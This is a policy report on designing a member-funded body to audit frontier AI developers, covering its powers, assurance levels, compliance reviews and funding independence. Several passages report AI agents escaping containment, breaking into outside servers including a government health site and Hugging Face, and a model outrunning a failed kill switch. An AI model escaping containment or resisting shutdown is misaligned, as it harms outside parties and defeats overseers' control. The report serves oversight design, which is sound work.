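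These bodies differ most in how much they depend on government power. FINRA needs a law that bars non-members from doing business. The PCAOB needs a law that lets it collect money from companies it does not inspect, and it also needs an established auditing profession. Competing inspectors need settled standards and someone, such as a customs officer, an insurer or a port inspector, who turns away clients without a certificate. AI has neither settled standards nor an established auditing profession, and a developer in the United States can release a model that no outsider has approved.

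INPO is the only one of these models that American developers could copy by contract alone. But INPO also relies on the state, because its members already held licences that the NRC could suspend, and on insurance, which they all needed. An AI body that copied INPO's private grades and its board of chief executives would have the parts most open to abuse without either support. CAISI, the government's testing office, cannot stop a developer from operating, and AI developers have no mutual insurer that reads the inspection reports.

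The public regulator can also weaken because the private body seems strong. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's robust safety culture. INPO is a large part of why that culture has its reputation. If the NRC reduces its oversight far enough, INPO will have to show how well it works with less regulatory backing, just as new companies are deciding whether to join.

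## Deciding what the body may require, test and certify

The founders' agreement has to list what the new body may do, whichever existing body they copy. It could write requirements, run evaluations, audit whole organisations, accredit other auditors, collect incident reports, or rule on whether a developer may release a model. Each power has its own costs and needs its own experts, and several interfere with one another.

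### Six powers and their conflicts

Writing requirements probably costs less than testing or certifying. It takes a small group of engineers who know how training runs work, plus auditors who can tell whether compliance with a draft rule could be checked. But the work never ends, because standards usually take years to revise and AI changes within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests fixing general goals and letting the detailed practices change. It also warns that companies tend to work towards whatever a rule measures, even when doing so no longer improves safety.

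An auditor that wrote a rule is reluctant to find fault with it. Suppose a member reviews every alert within 24 hours, as required, and one of its agents still breaks into another company's servers because the alerts never covered that behaviour. The member complied, so whoever drafted the rule is at fault. Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) reports a related objection to SAFA, that its founders would write the rules and then be assessed under them. The body can at least have different staff draft and audit, and require its auditors to report any rule that members meet without becoming safer.

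Running evaluations costs far more. Evaluators need computing power, specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, and a steady supply of secret questions. Brundage and colleagues put Britain's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and METR at 21 to 50 people. A body that tested every new model from three members in several fields would probably need to be closer in size to the institute than to METR. Running evaluations also conflicts with auditing, because an auditor has to ask whether a developer's tests were good enough, and if the auditor's colleagues ran them, it is judging their work. SAFA's founders had reportedly not settled whether it would run evaluations as of late September, although *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays an earlier CNN report of talks about a body to test models before deployment.

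Hardly any single firm has all the skills needed to audit an organisation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared possible reviewers. The four largest accounting firms know risk management and compliance work but have little or no background in frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. Joint teams would combine this knowledge but make it less clear who is responsible for the conclusion. Auditing also conflicts with giving advice. A member that fails will ask how to fix the problem, and auditors who design the remedy will later have to assess it. They can instead explain which part of the requirement the member missed and leave the repair to the member.

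Accreditation is cheaper than auditing because the body examines only a sample of other people's work. Its staff must still be skilled enough to do a back-check, which means repeating part of an audit to see whether they get the same result. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards. They also propose a basic certificate for individuals, with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, and limited technical roles for people who have no certificate yet. Strict entry rules would be hard to apply at first because, by their estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. The body should either audit or accredit, because if it did both it would license its own competitors without being licensed itself.

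A body that collects incident reports needs analysts to sort them and security specialists to investigate the worst, and it could receive an enormous number. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The body therefore needs a narrow definition of what members must report at once, such as any unauthorised action on an outsider's computers or any failed shutdown. On 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

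Staff will report fewer near misses if they expect each report to lead to an adverse finding. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, an official review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement of new AI rules does not address limits on the use of information from such reports. A member-funded auditor could promise never to use a promptly filed report as evidence against the member that filed it, and could treat concealing an incident as a serious breach. The auditor could still establish the same facts by other means.

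Ruling on releases needs few extra staff, but mistakes can do serious harm. A wrongful refusal could cost a developer months of sales, and a wrongful approval could expose the public to a dangerous model. Somebody also has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which test results can't settle. At present the developer decides, as OpenAI did at the end of September when it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, but the evidence would then come from companies that gain from a delay. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is already "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. If a body run by three developers blocked a fourth developer's product, he would have good reason to investigate.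 Once the body has approved a model, every later audit or incident report about that model could show that the body was wrong.

The body can get some of the effect without this power. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer state before a review which actions it will delay if the reviewer finds it noncompliant in certain key areas. The body then only issues a finding, and the developer delays those actions because it has already promised to. Their version lets the developer act only on findings it agrees with, and a member-funded auditor would have to remove that exception.

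For a new body with three members, the safest combination is to write requirements, audit members against them, and run an incident desk under separate management. It can buy evaluations from outside organisations and leave accreditation to someone else. SAFA's reported plan also includes standards, rules for incident reports and support for outside testing, but it would have the body accredit auditors and does not mention the body doing audits itself.

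### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

- A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may examine the best-behaved one.
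- The developer may later loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool. The audit result then describes a configuration that no longer exists.
- Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to fulfil it when other software lets it chain many small actions.
- The public product may be well guarded while the stored files of the model are not. A thief who copies the files leaves every public safeguard behind. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

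Events in 2026 support this argument. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had broken out of the closed environments meant to contain them. A test of the product customers receive would not have covered how well those environments were built or who was watching them.

A company audit covers the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. To assess how the company uses its models internally, the auditor needs a list of every model that employees can run and what each is allowed to do. To assess information security, it checks who can access the model files and the training systems. It also reads the records of past releases and interviews staff to see whether the company followed its written procedure for safety decisions. Finally, it compares the developer's records with its hardware,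 because if the records account for only part of the computing power, the rest could have trained an undisclosed model.

Brundage and colleagues want these audits to address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The list covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI or did not cause very significant harm. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI leave out harm from people's interactions with AI. A new body might also postpone work on this category, since it requires different experts, but should then state that openly in its mandate.

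A company-wide audit is slower than a model test, and its result is harder to express as a number. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out AI assessments and could gain from more demand for them. Even so, each of the four errors can occur however good the model test is.

### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They don't rate the developer's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

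| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; selected internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
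| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | More technical data on key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, continuous | The inner workings of all models; any system, decision or relevant employee; automated monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
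| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection and unannounced visits by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it had reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. A reader who sees only "passed" can't tell these findings apart, and members will be tempted to quote the verdict alone, so the body should print the level and its assumptions beside every finding.

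Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

The cost estimates are given with "very high uncertainty". Still, one AAL-2 audit a year for each of three members would start at about $3 million in total, a small sum compared with INPO's $110 million budget. Access and qualified people are likely to be scarcer than money. The two lower levels also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor, and a body that depends on its members for income may find it awkward to ask for a level that drops that assumption.

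### Checking a developer against its own framework

Many developers have published a safety framework, which describes how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 in May 2025. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company follows its framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such a review.

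This is an attractive first job for a member-funded auditor. The members have already accepted the text, so nobody has to negotiate a common standard first, and the reviewer can concentrate on evidence. Reviews may also change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but they offer no measurements from AI companies because hardly any such reviews had taken place.

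A company can follow a weak framework perfectly. If one developer promises monthly security tests and misses one, it fails its review, while another that promises "appropriate testing" and does very little passes. If customers and journalists take these results at face value, the first developer will learn to promise less. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A body that does only compliance reviews should never describe its verdict as a judgement that a developer is safe.

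Auditors sometimes cannot tell even whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which it would comply with whether or not it sought any. In its first framework, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Homewood and colleagues propose replacing optional clauses with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that", and having reviewers list every promise that is too vague to check.

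They also describe how to break a broad objective into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Controls are much easier to audit than the objective, but the audit can become a formality, because a reviewer can confirm that the meeting took place without learning whether anyone there noticed that the safety case was out of date. At least some controls should therefore cover results as well as activity.

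To stop members from passing review by weakening their commitments, the body can review the version of each framework in force when the review period began and publish a list of everything the member has weakened since. It can also set a minimum standard for all members, regardless of their own frameworks.

### Turning a promise into a requirement

A developer that promises "we test for dangerous capabilities before release" could keep that promise by asking a model ten questions on the morning of the launch. The promise doesn't specify which capabilities count, who tests, which version they test or what happens if the result is alarming. It also doesn't cover use inside the company. A checkable version could read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

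| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A member plans to give customers, the public or employees outside the development team access to a newly trained or retrained model, or to connect a tested model to new tools. |
| **Deadline** | An evaluator chosen by the body receives the final version at least 20 business days before that access begins. |
| **Evidence owed** | The member supplies a unique identifier for the version, access with and without safety filters, all its own test results including abandoned runs, and the signed decision to release. |
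| **Pass condition** | The evaluator has completed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evasion of human control. The version released is the version tested. Wherever the model scored above the body's limit, the safeguards prescribed for that score held up against the evaluator's attempts to break them. |

The 20 days come from the AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio's four days with Astra did not meet. Suppose a member hands over a model on time and then, nine days before launch, retrains it to write better code. The original promise would allow this, but under the requirement the identifiers would no longer match, so the member would have to submit the new version or fail. The body could allow a shorter period for small changes, but the evaluator should decide what counts as small.

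The last sentence of the pass condition matters most, because without it a member could test a model thoroughly, discover that it gives excellent advice on making a pathogen, release it anyway and receive a clean finding. That sentence lets the body influence releases through a limit set in advance for everyone, so the body never has to rule on a particular product. But members' engineers will know roughly how their next models are likely to score, and may propose a limit just above that. The body should fix the limits before those models are tested and give the final say to people who don't work for a member.

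The requirement names the fields to test but not the specific tests, because developers would know from a published list what to train for. Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors must be free to choose their own methods and measures. Homewood and colleagues observe that staff may behave better around an expected review. If a release triggers the review, any improvement would come when the risk is high, which is an advantage over a yearly visit. But months can pass between releases, so the body needs a yearly review as well.

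### Which developers and models to cover

A mandate needs a threshold, usually based on computing power, revenue or capability. Computing power is easy to count, and a developer can predict before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. Early rules counted the computation used in pre-training, which is the first stage of building a language model and was once by far the largest. Brundage and colleagues note that later training by trial and error, and the computation a model uses while answering, have since become more important. A threshold based on pre-training alone can therefore miss a very capable model.

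Revenue is also easy to verify, and using it spares small companies. But it is a poor measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a developer that may not prioritise outside customers. It could build a very powerful model with almost no sales.

Capability is the criterion closest to what the body cares about. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A system must therefore nearly equal today's leader to qualify if the best scores have barely changed in a year, but can be far behind if they have risen sharply. The definition also misses specialised models, such as one trained on biological data that does poorly on general tests but could still help someone design a pathogen. Nor can the body know whether a model falls within its mandate until someone has tested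 it.

These weaknesses differ, so a body can combine the measures. It could use computing power to decide which models a member must register, and then use capability to decide how deep the audit goes, with a separate limit for dangerous skills in particular fields. The body should review all the numbers at least once a year.

The choice of threshold also affects competition. Infobae asks whether SAFA might set standards that only its three founders can meet, and 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. Google can easily afford half a million dollars for an AAL-1 audit, but that price could stop a start-up from launching a product. Homewood and colleagues add that some costs of a review stay the same however small its scope. Lower fees and lighter audits for small developers would help, provided that a model with dangerous abilities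 gets a full audit whoever made it.

Open-weight developers, which publish their model files for anyone to download, need partly different requirements. They can't monitor how people use the model, withdraw it after an accident or stop users from removing its safety training. Requirements to monitor customers make little sense for them, so tests before publication matter more. The evaluator should also retrain the model to make it more dangerous, since others will be able to do the same. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on its open model gpt-oss and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Brundage and colleagues designed their audit framework for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open ones, so a body would have to adapt it.

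The body has no power over developers that stay out, and Meta has already argued against a joint body. But the body can test any model that the public can use, including those of Meta and Chinese developers. It should call the result an evaluation, because it will have seen nothing inside the company. It also needs to run the same tests on its members' public models and publish both sets of results together, so that three companies aren't paying for criticism of their competitors alone.

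## Fixing the funding so that payment buys no influence

Even a precise requirement protects nobody if a developer can punish the auditor for applying it. A company that pays for its own audit can usually choose the auditor, set the fee and stop paying. An audit body can take developers' money without giving them these powers, but it needs a separate rule to remove each one.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a firm known for leniency, which gives other firms a reason to be lenient too. Pooling developers' payments prevents this only if the pool's own staff assign the auditors. If the body has permanent inspectors, a member should have no say in which team visits, except that it may object to a named person over a specific conflict of interest.

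A company that sets the fee can limit the findings without discussing them, because an auditor paid for two weeks can't finish three months of work. The remedy is to fix the total budget for several years and agree on a formula for dividing it before any audit begins. A member then owes the same amount whether it passes or fails, and whether the auditor needs 100 hours or 1,000.

A developer's power to stop paying its auditor works mainly as a threat. Advance payment, a reserve and an exit fee all weaken that threat, although a voluntary body can never remove it completely.

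Anthropic keeps all three powers in its arrangement with Accenture. According to CNBC, Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that before publishing an unfavourable report, an auditor has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

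### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these powers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires a private auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year and measures what comes out of the pipes and chimneys.

The system had reasonable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

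Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 240 plants stayed under the old rules, and the other 233 got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
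- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

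Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good, compared with only 19 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

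The new rules cut these false reports by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them. This is encouraging for an AI body, which will have to recruit from a small pool of people who already know the developers. It can get better reports from the same auditors by changing who hires them and who checks their work.

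Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under one and a half times the limit.

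Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Reported pollution jumped at the plants with the new rules just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have helped, but something else might have changed at the same moment. Two years is also too short to tell whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

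The source of the money matters more for AI. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central pool, and the audited plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. A public inspectorate would be closer to that arrangement than a pool funded by the audited companies. The experiment supports stopping each developer from choosing and directly paying its auditor, but it did not test whether auditors stay honest when all their income still comes from the group they audit.

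Back-checks are the cheapest part of the package to copy. For instance, a second team could re-examine 40 of the 200 alerts that the auditor sampled in the earlier example. Back-checks work less well for judgements, such as whether managers took a warning seriously, because two competent auditors can disagree without either being lenient.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 would apply much of this to AI. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from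 industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, could recruit the founding members and provide the first money.

The fund would choose assessors from organisations that met published criteria, such as a record of trying to break AI systems and good security of their own, and would rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Rotation has a drawback that did not arise in Gujarat, where a visit took about a day. A new AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems fit together, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

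This plan deals well with the choice of auditor but less well with the other two powers, because the contribution is voluntary and the proposal sets no minimum term, notice period or charge for leaving. Setting the contribution as a percentage of capital spending also ties the auditor's income to the industry's growth. If developers cut back on data centres after an accident, the fund would shrink just when the auditor had most to investigate.

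Capital spending is also an awkward base for setting fees. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may own few data centres, while the cloud company builds them for thousands of customers. Both could dispute how much of the spending counts as AI development. A fixed budget that members divide among themselves avoids part of the problem, because a dispute over the base changes who pays but not how much the auditor receives.

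### Money that a founder can't take back

Meta used a trust to protect the income of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, in which trustees hold the money for a stated purpose and the founder cannot reclaim it. The company expected the money to last about six years, and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees approve the board's budget, so Meta can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries.

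The trust protects only the money already in it. Meta chose the first trustees, and it decides whether to add more. As the balance falls, the board has more reason to avoid quarrelling with its only substantial funder. Secure income also did not widen the board's powers. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, but it could only recommend improvements.

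Three developers could use a trust in the same way, with a deed that defines its purpose as auditing the members rather than serving them. An endowment would need $3 billion to yield $120 million a year at a 4 percent return. A rolling trust, in which members pay each year's levy three years early, would cost far less. The trustees would receive the money for 2030 in 2027, so a member that left after an unfavorable audit would already have paid for the next three years of audits. The main difficulty would be starting the trust, because members would have to pay several years' levies at once.

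### Dividing the bill

Suppose the body has three members, A, B and C, and costs $120 million a year, slightly more than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does. The members could split the cost equally, in proportion to revenue, or in proportion to training compute (the amount of computation they use to train models).

Charging every member an equal share is the simplest arrangement. Nobody has to disclose anything, and no member pays enough to dominate the others. But a start-up would owe as much as Google, so an equal levy could keep small developers out of a body that should include them.

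Revenue is as easy to check for AI developers as it is for FINRA's member firms, but Google earns most of its money from advertising. A levy on total revenue would charge Google for a business that has little to do with training frontier models, while a levy on AI revenue alone would require deciding how much search advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. Under either levy, a developer with hardly any sales would pay almost nothing.

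Training compute follows the auditor's workload more closely, since a developer that trains more models gives the auditor more to examine. The measure should include all training in the previous year, including the later stages that older legal thresholds leave out. Members will still want exemptions, but it is better to count everything and accept some unfairness. Charging for safety experiments seems perverse, yet if they are exempt, members will label a good deal of other research as safety research.

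A compute levy can also reveal secrets, because members who know the formula and see each other's bills can work out one another's share of total training compute. An outside accountant should therefore collect the figures, place members in broad bands and show each member only its own calculation. This also reduces the legal risk of competitors exchanging sensitive information.

The founders could combine the methods by dividing half the budget equally and half by compute. Each member would pay $20 million toward the equal half. With compute shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, A would pay another $30 million, B $18 million and C $12 million. The table compares this with the simpler formulas, using invented revenue shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The last column shows how long the body could replace A's payments from a reserve of one year's budget.

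| Formula | A pays | B pays | C pays | Reserve lasts if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | $40m | $40m | $40m | 3 years |
| **Revenue** | $72m | $36m | $12m | 1.7 years |
| **Training compute** | $60m | $36m | $24m | 2 years |
| **Half equal, half compute** | $50m | $38m | $32m | 2.4 years |

The more closely a levy follows a member's size, the more the auditor depends on its largest member. The mixed formula is a reasonable compromise for three large companies, but it suits newcomers badly. A fourth member with 2 percent of the compute would owe $15 million from the half split equally and only $1.2 million from the half split by compute. The equal half should therefore apply only to members above a certain size, with a small flat fee for the rest.

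### When the largest payer leaves

If A leaves, the body loses the $50 million a year that A pays under the mixed formula. A reserve of $120 million covers that loss for 2.4 years if B and C keep paying the same amounts. If the body instead applied its formula to the two remaining members, B's annual bill would rise from $38 million to $66 million and C's from $32 million to $54 million, giving both a strong reason to leave too. The founding agreement should freeze the remaining members' payments until the reserve runs out, so that the body has time to find new members or reduce its work in an orderly way.

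A notice period delays the point at which the body starts drawing on its reserve. If A has to give 12 months' notice, A pays another $50 million and the body has 3.4 years before it must cut anything. An exit payment equal to one year's levy adds another year.

| Terms of departure | A still pays | Time before cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reserve only** | Nothing | 2.4 years |
| **Reserve and 12 months' notice** | $50m | 3.4 years |
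| **Reserve, notice and exit payment** | $100m | 4.4 years |

These terms also weaken A's threat to leave. Leaving would save A $50 million in the first year without them, but nothing for two years with both. If the audits continue during the notice period, A also can't avoid a finding that the auditors are already working on.

A member could stop paying without resigning, so the agreement should treat a missed payment as notice to leave. A member that disputes its bill should pay it before contesting it. The exit payment should be held in a separate account from the day a member joins, because a company that has just left in anger is unlikely to transfer $50 million promptly. Courts in the United States and England may also refuse to enforce a charge whose only purpose is to punish, so the founders should base the amount on real costs, such as leases, staff contracts and audits that the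 body has to finish or abandon. If they set it too high, developers may not join.

The reserve has to exist before any member leaves. If members built it up over four years with a 25 percent surcharge, A would pay an extra $12.5 million a year, B $9.5 million and C $8 million. After the first year the body would hold only $30 million, enough to replace A's payments for about seven months, so losing a member would do the most financial harm during the early audits. Paying for the whole reserve at the start would double the first year's bills to $100 million, $76 million and $64 million, but these sums are small beside the capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie cite.

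A reserve gives little protection against members acting together. If A and B both left, the reserve alone would last about 16 months. If all three stayed but agreed to halve the budget, the exit terms would never apply. The agreement should fix the total for at least five years and raise it automatically with the cost of specialist staff and computing. Otherwise, members could regain the influence that the formula removed through board votes on each year's budget.

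### How existing evaluators handle money

METR refuses developers' money even for work that a developer requests. After OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the report about the incident. CNBC reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. METR's donors include foundations, pooled funds, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

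METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now bars gifts from laboratory employees and gifts made at their direction.

Refusing this money has not kept METR small. On 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, while CNBC found total contributions of $13.6 million for 2024. But $71 million would pay for only about seven months of the body in the example. Donors can also lose interest, and their gifts, unlike a levy, are voluntary. Philanthropy can evidently support a strong evaluator, but it is a less certain way to fund a body that has to inspect every member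 each year for decades.

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a younger organisation, as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that it takes no cash from frontier developers but does accept credits for using their models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, from the news aggregator AllMind, reports that AVERI had $7.5 million at its launch in January 2026, out of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff over two years. That target is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $120 million would pay for about 260 people for a year, with nothing left over for large-scale testing.

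AVERI avoids developers' money, but some of its donors still have an interest in auditing. AllMind says they include Fathom, which campaigns for government-licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems. Both would benefit if outside audits became normal. These donors probably favour more scrutiny, which is less worrying than a developer favouring less, but an auditor can also exaggerate a danger to please a donor.

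METR and AVERI both accept free use of models. This still gives developers some leverage, because an evaluator that had to pay for access might have to drop some of its tests. A member-funded auditor can easily avoid this problem by using the levy to buy access at the published price, which returns part of the members' money to them as revenue.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded with academics and civil society groups, accepts corporate money. It doesn't audit anyone, but its rules show how far unconditional gifts can limit a donor's influence. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding consists of charitable contributions for general operations, which the company can't earmark for a project or exchange for a service. This prevents a company from paying for a study it likes and withholding money from one it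 doesn't. But company partners contribute annually, and a company that dislikes the organisation's work as a whole can presumably stop contributing, so unconditional funding also needs a long commitment.

Epoch AI, a research institute known for its benchmarks, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also receives money from AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024 and later conceded that it should have told the contributing mathematicians earlier. Critics could then question OpenAI's scores on the benchmark even without evidence that the company had misused its access. A member-funded auditor should publish its funding agreements before its first finding.

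### Donors who own shares in the developers

A member-funded auditor may also want donations, to reduce its dependence on the levy. But many of the people rich enough and interested enough to donate have invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt all took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. Moskovitz and his wife are the largest funders of Coefficient Giving, which is on AllMind's list of AVERI's donors. All three men have supported AI safety work for years, and nothing suggests that any of them tried to influence a finding.

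A donor may still gain or lose far more from an audit than the size of the gift. Someone who owns 1 percent of a developer worth $500 billion has a $5 billion stake. If an audit report moves the developer's value by 2 percent, this donor gains or loses $100 million. A donor who has invested in one developer could also profit from a harsh report about its competitor.

METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not cover all donors with a stake in a developer, and an early investor or a former employee may own much more than a current one. Banning gifts from all shareholders would go too far, because anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns a little of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Restrictions should apply to concentrated holdings. The body could require large donors to declare any stake in a developer worth more than, say, a tenth of their wealth or $10 million. It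 could refuse gifts from donors above that threshold, or cap their combined gifts at 5 percent of its budget. Donors should also never see a finding before the public does, since advance knowledge of a report on a listed company would be valuable to a trader. Shares owned by the auditor's staff raise the same problem more directly.

The auditor's own savings also need a rule. METR accepts gifts of stock, and an auditor that does the same should sell any shares in a developer on the day they arrive. The auditor also has to invest its $120 million reserve. An American stock index fund would put several million dollars of it into Alphabet, and more into the companies that supply AI developers with chips and data centres. The auditor would then lose money whenever its findings alarmed investors. Short-term government bonds earn less in most years, but an audit report is unlikely to change their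 price.

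## Limiting the members' control

Members that can't cut the auditor's budget can still weaken its audits by helping to pick a timid chief executive or delaying an awkward rule, without disputing any findings. The founders therefore have to specify in the charter who makes such decisions. They shouldn't exclude members from them altogether, because members have knowledge that the auditor lacks and can leave if the body is voluntary.

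### Six decisions that come before any finding

Whoever draws up the shortlist for the board rules out most candidates, so the independent directors should draw it up themselves after a public call for names. Members can suggest people and point out conflicts of interest, which is useful because few outsiders know who understands how developers train large models. The first board has no predecessors to nominate it, so the founders could ask several outside institutions, such as an academy of engineering, a university and a consumer organisation, to appoint one or two directors each, and give up any right to refuse them. With a single six-year term, directors would not have to please whoever might renominate them.

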